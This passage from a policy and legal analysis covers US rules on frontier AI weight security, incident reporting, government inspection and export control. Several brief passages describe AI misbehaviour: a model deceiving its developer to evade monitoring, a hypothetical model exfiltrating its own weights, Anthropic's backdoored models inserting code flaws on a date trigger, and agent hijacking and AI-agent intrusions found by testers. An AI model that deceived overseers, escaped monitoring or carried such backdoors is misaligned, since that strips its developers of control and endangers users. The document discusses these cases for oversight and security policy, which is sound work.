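State officials may not see those details either. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that redacts a document must keep the full version for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This is one of the bill's more important differences from the state laws, but it would also put the security plans of every large US developer in one office, and foreign intelligence services would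 want to read them.

Auditors would see more than the state agencies. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) entitles an auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can forbid copying and even note-taking. After the audit, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report. Federal officials may bring outside scrutiny sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" on advanced AI has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

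All these documents contain information about weights and how companies handle them. No measure in the table would require a developer to give the government the weights themselves, though some other bills would.

The ownership statements can reveal little about publicly traded developers. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more if it is privately held, but only those with 50% or more if it is publicly traded. The FRONTIER Act copies both figures. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its list might be empty. The founders' holding company has just over half of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits, and the New York act doesn't make clear whether that counts as a 50% "interest".

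These statements also cover who owns the companies, while the 2023 order covered the weights. New York requires a new statement when "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", but no state requires developers to report who holds copies.

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose an intruder breaks into a large developer's network in January 2027 and copies the complete weights of its newest model. The developer discovers the theft the next morning. The state laws apply because the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The thief has not yet used the copy, and nobody has been hurt.

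The developer would not have to report this theft to California, New York or Illinois. All three states' laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to, or modification or copying of, a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

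The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the injury requirement among the changes made to SB 53 in response to its opponents. The change limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the condition from the law as enacted.

New York lawmakers made a similar change. Their original bill required developers to report theft, accidental release or "escape" of the weights if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 had used nearly the same test. The theft of a leading model would probably have met it, because the thief could remove the model's refusals and run it without supervision.

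| Measure | Must the developer report the theft? | Deadline for reportable incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Probably, as an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| SB 53, California | No, unless someone dies or is injured | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, original bill | Probably, as an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No, unless someone dies or is injured | 72 hours |
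| SB 315, Illinois | No, unless someone dies or is injured | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | 72 hours |

Under the state laws, a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights without triggering any report. But if the model copied its own weights to an outside server by deceiving the company's monitoring, the fourth category would probably apply, because it does not require an injury.

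Suppose that six months later the thief uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The states' deadlines start to run once the developer discovers, or has good reason to believe, that the theft resulted in a death. But the developer receives no information from a copy on the thief's machines, so it may never connect the attack with its model. Even if it does, the authorities will have lost six months in which they could have looked for the file or warned likely targets.

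The FRONTIER Act would remove this delay. Under the July text, accessing, copying or modifying weights without authorisation is an incident even if it causes no harm. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. The June federal draft also didn't require actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, but it allowed 15 days.

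One can reasonably argue for some limit, because "unauthorised access" could include an engineer who opened a folder on Monday after their permission expired on Friday. The July text allows a penalty of $1 million for each day of delay, so a company that feared the penalty would report such cases, and officials would have to read the reports. But an injury requirement is a poor solution, because the damage from stolen weights usually comes later, if at all. A better rule would require a report whenever someone takes a usable copy, and apply the older "increased risk" test to lesser breaches.

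New York's penalties are also smaller. A large developer that fails to report an incident risks up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer could face $30 million in penalties for failing to report for 30 days.

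A federal law could give states better information without changing their definitions. New York, for example, may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. A developer that chose this route would have to send the state a copy of every incident report it filed with federal authorities. If Congress passed the July definition and New York accepted the federal rule, the state would learn of thefts that developers don't have to report under its own law.

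Other rules may already require disclosure of our imaginary theft. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. Losing a leading model would almost certainly be material for Anthropic. In Europe, developers that have signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and the code gives copying of weights as an example. The European authorities and Anthropic's shareholders might therefore learn of the theft even if California's emergency office does not.

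The public would learn little from the state incident reports, which are exempt from public-records laws. Officials publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier companies, even an anonymised total could identify one of them, which gives officials a reason to keep it vague.

### Models and holders outside the rules

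All of these measures except the original order's special rule for biology depend on a threshold of 10^26 operations, and many leading models now fall below it. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If his figures count training as the statutes do, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models are not legally "frontier models". Stealing one would then not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states, even if the thief caused an injury with it.

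Kimi K3 may fall below the threshold too. By the same estimate as for Apertus, and counting only the 104 billion weights that K3 uses for each token, the number of training tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations is

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

or about 160 trillion. That is more than ten times what Llama 3 learned from, although reinforcement learning would add to K3's total.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed computation threshold covers fewer models of a given ability over time. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have made this worse, because it let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. California requires its technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027, though the legislature would have to adopt them. The first New York bill partly addressed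 the problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, however little computation the distillation took, but the amended act does not cover them.

The other gap is that someone who merely holds the weights has no duties, because a frontier developer is defined as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to. A cloud company that stores the weights doesn't have to report a break-in to the state, though its contract probably requires it to tell the developer. If a developer sold a finished model to a company that had never trained one, the buyer would not have to publish a framework or report a theft. The original New York bill addressed this by making anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights in a model responsible for it. Those rights are uncertain, so lawyers would have argued about what "full" meant, but the amended act has no replacement for that rule.

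### Security standards for weights

The state laws let each developer decide how much security to use, but the developer's framework must cover how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. That phrase presumably includes the weights of a model that customers use through an API, since the model has been released but its weights have not. The FRONTIER Act's phrase, "nonpublic model weights", is clearer.

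A developer must follow the framework it publishes, and New York can fine a large developer that does not. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible, though New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may limit this somewhat. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a court could have found a developer's security unreasonable even if the developer had done everything it promised.

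People who want a more exact standard usually start with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as stealing a password or exploiting an unknown software flaw. Others involve bribing or blackmailing staff, entering a building, or tampering with equipment before it arrives. Many of these methods had already worked against other targets.

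Nevo and colleagues then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | $1 million, ten people and several months |
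| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million, a hundred people and a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion, a thousand people and several years |

Their first recommendations were simple. A developer should keep its weights on a small number of closely watched systems, reduce the number of people who can access the weights, and prevent programs that use the weights from being used to copy them. The top level of security was far harder to reach, and they thought no company could do it without years of work and government help. A popular model is harder to protect because it has to run on thousands of machines in many data centres, each of which needs the weights.

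Companies have adopted parts of this approach. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched RAND's levels to particular dangerous abilities, so that more dangerous models would get stronger protection. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with Claude Opus 4. Its more than one hundred controls included requiring two people to approve certain kinds of access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Anthropic did not promise that the standard would stop the most sophisticated attackers, including state agencies and some insiders.

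Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights without disrupting service, because the model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a group of machines limited to one megabyte a second could send out 250,000 tokens a second, enough for several thousand users reading replies at once. At that speed, a file as large as Kimi K3's weights (1.56 terabytes) would take 18 days to send, compared with 21 minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. The delay gives the developer time to notice the theft, but it doesn't stop someone who can carry the weights out on a drive.

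Government standards have developed more slowly. In April 2024, the National Security Agency and its partners issued voluntary guidance that recommended keeping weights in an isolated, tightly restricted store. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys that address theft, among other risks. Those requirements would bind developers only through their defence contracts.

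No US law appears to require every frontier developer to meet RAND's levels or any comparable standard. The July text of the FRONTIER Act could have led to such a standard, because it gave the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including their sections on weight security.

### The break-ins of October 2026

Two incidents in October 2026 involved the kinds of attack that the RAND study described. On October 9, an OpenAI engineer was arrested, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). A recording could still help someone trying to obtain the weights, for instance by revealing where they are stored or who can approve access.

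The other incident was an intrusion at Anthropic. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

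The case is modest evidence that Anthropic had separated its weights from its office systems, as Nevo and colleagues recommended. It doesn't show how well the separation would hold against a patient attacker, because Cathedral's agents may not have tried to cross it. An attacker can use messages and staff records to plan a second attack, since they can help identify the people with access and make an impostor more convincing.

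SB 53 was the only one of these state laws in force in October, and it did not require either company to report the incident. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not have required a report either, because as far as anyone knows, nobody reached the weights. A similar case at OpenAI in early 2023 stayed private for more than a year. Metz (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that a hacker had entered an internal forum and taken details of the company's technology, though not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

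## Can the government require developers to hand over their weights or open them to inspection?

No federal statute in force expressly requires a developer to open its weights to government inspectors or to supply a copy. Congress could probably require either, though it might have to pay for some uses of a copy. Inspection would let officials check a model themselves, whereas even an honest incident report contains only what the developer knows about it. The Trump administration has obtained early access to new models by agreement, but developers were under enough pressure that it is doubtful they agreed voluntarily.

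### Degrees of access

In API testing, an inspector sends prompts and reads the replies, as a customer would. This shows what ordinary users can get from the model, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out one that happens three times in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures.

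Hidden behaviour is harder still to find this way. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never typed "2024" would probably have missed the flaws.

A developer can also switch off its filters for the inspector, or supply a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. This is a better way to learn what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get out of the model, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The weights stay with the developer, but the inspector's account becomes a target because anyone who breaks into it can use an unguarded model.

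White-box access lets inspectors read a model's internal activity or fine-tune the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, Anthropic found that a simple classifier could use that activity to predict, with very few errors, when a model was about to misbehave. The company cautioned that the flaw had been planted and might be easier to detect than one that arises on its own. White-box access also brings more people close to the weights, which raises the risk of a leak, and inspectors may learn design secrets valuable to rivals. Inspecting the model on the developer's premises limits both risks.

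An agency with its own copy of a model's weights can run any test without the developer watching. This is useful for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where sending test questions to a company's servers would disclose classified information. Such testing doesn't always require a permanent copy, however. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a top-secret environment in 2024 with Anthropic's cooperation. A copy that the government keeps is one more that could be stolen. Officials could also use it for purposes other than testing, or remove the model's refusals.

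A common argument for custody is that officials need to know the model they tested is the one the company released. They can check this without keeping the weights. An inspector can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if any weight changes, and later compare it with the hash of the file on the developer's servers.

### Access by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and promised it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI said at the time that developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Public descriptions of the agreements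 mention access to models but not copies of weights.

In 2025, CAISI used this limited access to find two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking such agents could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models broadly, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The White House had pulled an earlier version on May 21. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that this draft would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days' access, and that the president worried about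 slowing US companies in their competition with China. The signed order reduced the period to 30 days.

The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the design of the order's "classified benchmarking process", Just Security reports. The process measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and sets the level at which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also has a role in the designation, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers may ask under section 3 whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government early access.

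The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners". They are not a waiting period before public release, for which the order sets no deadline. According to an analysis in Just Security, the government's access might end after 30 days or continue by agreement, and the government and the developer could keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies submit closed models for government review under security terms that both sides accept. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* adds that the review concerns cyber abilities and covers only "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. It leaves out open-weight models. By mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the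 framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, questions that Conner (2026) raised in *The Many Open Questions*. Nothing public indicates that the framework requires a copy of the weights.

### De facto licensing

In August, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration was in effect licensing AI models. The June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government.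 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner concludes that the executive branch now sets the standard for new models, picks who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. He considers this essentially a licensing system, although Congress never authorised one. He fears that a president could let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or hold back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to make any such power subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

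People with different politics reached similar conclusions. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout welcomed most of the order but warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

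Two releases are a small sample, and both companies had publicly welcomed the order. Lawfare quotes Altman's view that it "gets the balance right". OpenAI could have refused the request, but refusing would have been a considerable risk after what had just happened to Anthropic. The arrangement arguably protects developers less than licensing would, since an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

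A voluntary system also doesn't cover developers that won't cooperate, which is the main objection in Just Security's article on the benchmarking process. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders that audits should be mandatory and independent. The current system could therefore be too coercive for companies that need the government's goodwill and still have too little power over the rest.

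### Bills that would make access compulsory

Three proposals in Congress would replace or supplement these agreements with legal duties. (The FRONTIER Act's reporting and audit rules are a separate approach.)

| Arrangement | Who tests the model | Can officials stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | No | Voluntary |
| June order and August framework | Federal agencies | Not under the order itself | Voluntary; framework unpublished |
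| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Only if the developer fails to cooperate | Referred to committee in September 2025 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, because release requires approval | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Discussion draft |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Section 4 would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. They would have to supply, on request, "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", which may include code, training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters".

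A developer could use the word "necessary" to resist a transfer, arguing that the department doesn't need a copy if inspectors can do all their tests at the developer's offices. The bill has no procedure for settling that dispute, and until it was settled the developer would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A company that spends as much as Anthropic could easily afford the minimum fine, but the ban on deploying a model without complying would be much more serious.

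A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could release its model even after terrible test results, because the bill requires developers to cooperate with testing but not to pass. The ban on deployment also wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally, since "deploy" means giving people access outside the developer's custody. The duty to supply materials could start before deployment, however, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to begin a training run. The definition also includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a model, so it would cover a buyer that the state reporting laws miss.

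The programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. One of its tasks would be to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. That clause would not itself transfer any property. Developers have more reason to worry that the bill has no rules on how the department must guard the weights, when it must delete them, or whether other agencies may use them.

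In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for governing AI and finds only small faults in it. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day as Solender's article, reported that none of three AI proposals in the Senate, including Hawley's safety bill, had a timetable for a vote.

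Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Independent organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He introduced the bill a month before the end of the session, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

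The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models even before internal deployment, which the Hawley-Blumenthal ban would not require. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. CAISI could also require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the act's one Republican sponsor, describes its purpose as bringing in "an outside set of eyes". On-site evaluators could in principle have full white-box access while the developer and its hosts kept the only copies of the weights.

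Any of these schemes would need enough skilled testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI lacked the staff to finish in time, developers could release models without the evaluation. Under a licensing law, a shortage of testers would instead delay every new model, including harmless ones.

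### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's sharpest conflict with a developer in 2026 was over how the military could use a model it already had. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude ran on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses and gave it until the 27th to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide what the military wanted.

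Hegseth was asking for permission and possibly an altered model, not a copy of the weights. The Act's power to put government orders first might not have got him either one. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that it didn't supply Claude without them. The government would have replied that national defence can't depend on a vendor's policies. No court has decided this, because Anthropic refused the demand and Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

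Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement statutes. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of the designations. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing the government had punished it for its speech. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The administration was still defending the label in court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

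The dispute is directly relevant to proposals for handing over weights. A vendor's terms limit the government only as far as a court will enforce them. If the Energy Department had held a copy of Claude for safety tests, the Pentagon could have tried to fine-tune that copy for the use it wanted, without Anthropic's help. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill ties the transfer of weights to the testing programme but doesn't expressly forbid other uses afterwards.

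### Would a compelled transfer be a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on secret information is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides. Later law allowed the agency to use such data when considering rivals' applications, and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property the government can take. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data.

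| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | It promised no secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | It protected data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency broke that promise without adequate payment |
| After September 1978 | It said how the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

For the last period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides.

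If Congress passes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the weights of a closed model. To challenge the demand, the developer would first need a property interest in the weights, and its trade secret in them probably qualifies.

The developer also has to show that the government took something. Because the developer still has its own copy and can go on selling access, a court might find no taking if the department only tested the model and kept the weights confidential. Monsanto objected to the government disclosing its data and using it to benefit competitors. A developer's claim would be much stronger if the department passed the weights to a contractor that also builds models, or if an agency used its copy in place of a service it would otherwise have bought.

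The court would then ask what the developer knew when it trained the model. A model trained after the bill became law would resemble the last batch of data Monsanto submitted, because the law lists weights among the things the department may request and does not guarantee secrecy. The developer would have a stronger case for a model trained earlier, because it spent its money before any such demand existed.

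The government's weakest argument may be that developers accept the requirement in return for being allowed to sell their models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking where raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government. It rejected the argument that growers had accepted this as a condition of selling raisins, because selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. A developer would argue that the same is true of selling software. The government would answer that a model able to break into critical systems is more like a pesticide than a raisin. That answer is stronger for models with demonstrated dangerous abilities than for all models above a computing threshold. It also doesn't justify the bill's duty on developers that haven't yet released anything.

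A developer that won a takings claim would usually receive money rather than get its weights back. The Court did not block the statute in Monsanto's case and told the company to seek compensation from the government in the claims court. A copy of the weights would be hard to value. The developer may have lost very little if the copy never leaked, but could lose billions of dollars if a foreign agency stole it from the department. Courts generally treat an accidental loss as a possible tort rather than a taking, and many exceptions limit negligence suits against the government. The developer might therefore bear most of the cost of the government's poor security, unless Congress provided otherwise.

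The voluntary framework may protect a developer better than the bill would. If officials have promised in the agreed security terms to keep a model confidential, the developer is in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978.

On-site inspection would be easier for the government to defend. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule giving union organisers access to farms was a taking, but said that health and safety inspections generally are not. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, and it normally entitles businesses to have a neutral official review a demand for their records before they are penalised for refusing, so Congress would be wise to provide for that review.

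xAI has tried the trade-secret argument against a much smaller demand. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argued that this took its trade secrets, among other constitutional claims. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had spoken mostly in general terms and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data.

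The ruling is preliminary and does not change *Monsanto*. A developer resisting a demand for its weights could identify its secret more easily than xAI, because it could point to a particular file that no competitor has. But its case against inspection might be weaker, because an inspector can keep the weights secret, whereas California wanted xAI's information published.

### Oversight, theft and misuse

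Giving the government a copy of a model's weights adds more risk of theft before release than after the model is widely used. A popular model already runs in many data centres, so one more well-guarded site makes a modest difference. An unreleased model, the kind that pre-release testing covers, may exist in only one or two places. If the government's site were as secure as the developer's, a second location would roughly double the chance of theft.

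Government agencies have also lost very sensitive material. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Within months, criminals and foreign states used one of them in attacks, including the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals. The NSA is one of the best-defended organisations in the world, and it now leads the benchmarking of frontier models.

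For most purposes, white-box inspection at the developer's premises seems better than giving the government a copy of the weights. Inspectors get nearly all the same technical information, and they can use a hash to check that the released version is the one they inspected. Government custody is easier to justify for classified tests that can't be run at a company, or when officials have good evidence that a developer is interfering with inspections. Even then, a law could limit the copy to one isolated facility, forbid other uses and require deletion by a fixed date.

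These limits would do little to prevent the misuse that Conner fears. A president who controls the date of release can favour a friendly company without seeing its weights, and evaluators inside a company could pass on pressure to change a model's political answers. Moving the tests to independent organisations, as the MONITOR Act would, would help only partly, because officials would still decide on approval. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would do more, because a company could then show that the government had treated it differently from a rival with similar test results.

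## Can export law decide who may receive or use a model?

Export law gives the Commerce Department fairly solid grounds for deciding who abroad may receive a copy of a US model's weights. Its authority to decide who may use a model that never leaves the developer's servers is much more doubtful. In June 2026, the department assumed it had this authority when it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of the company's models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

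### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the agency's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover almost everything in the United States, US-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain controlled US parts or are made using controlled US technology. A Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment may therefore need a US licence to send a chip to China.

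Most items subject to the regulations don't need a licence. An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. BIS once gave model weights the code 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (software has a D). The exporter then checks the destination, the recipient and the purpose. An item that fits no entry is labelled EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or for certain prohibited uses. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

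Under the Act, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. BIS treats this "deemed export" as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip designer in Texas who shows controlled drawings to a colleague from India has exported them to India. If the colleague has a green card, there is no export, because US permanent residents are not foreign persons under the regulations.

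Technology and software fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on a public website normally qualifies. BIS therefore has little control over an open model's weights once the developer releases them.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. The department doesn't publish the letters, and they often come before a public rule. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia received a letter about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, and a general rule followed in October.

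### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put model weights on its control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the rule as a way to control the global spread of advanced AI by requiring licences for chips and for the weights of the most advanced models.

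The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule also covered certain closed weights produced abroad, because a foreign company could otherwise avoid it by training a model on American chips in its own country. For cloud companies, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* listed helping certain foreign companies train such a model as a red flag, a sign that a transaction may break the rules.

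BIS exempted published weights from its export controls. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the practical reason: nobody can contain a model's distribution after its weights are public. BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, because controlling them would achieve little if foreigners could download a better model. This exemption would have covered more closed models as open ones improved. By July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3, it might have covered many US models.

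BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but did not rescind it then, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) says it did. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace it, but did not amend the regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to determine whether the press release itself counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The firm noted that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying.

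The formal rescission came 18 months after the announcement. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So a control on weights was still in the regulations when the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

Commerce didn't use that control. It would have been a poor fit, because the government objected to people using Fable 5, and Anthropic had not sent anyone the model's weights. The control would also have covered Fable 5 only if Anthropic had trained it with more than 10^26 operations.

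### Eighteen days in June

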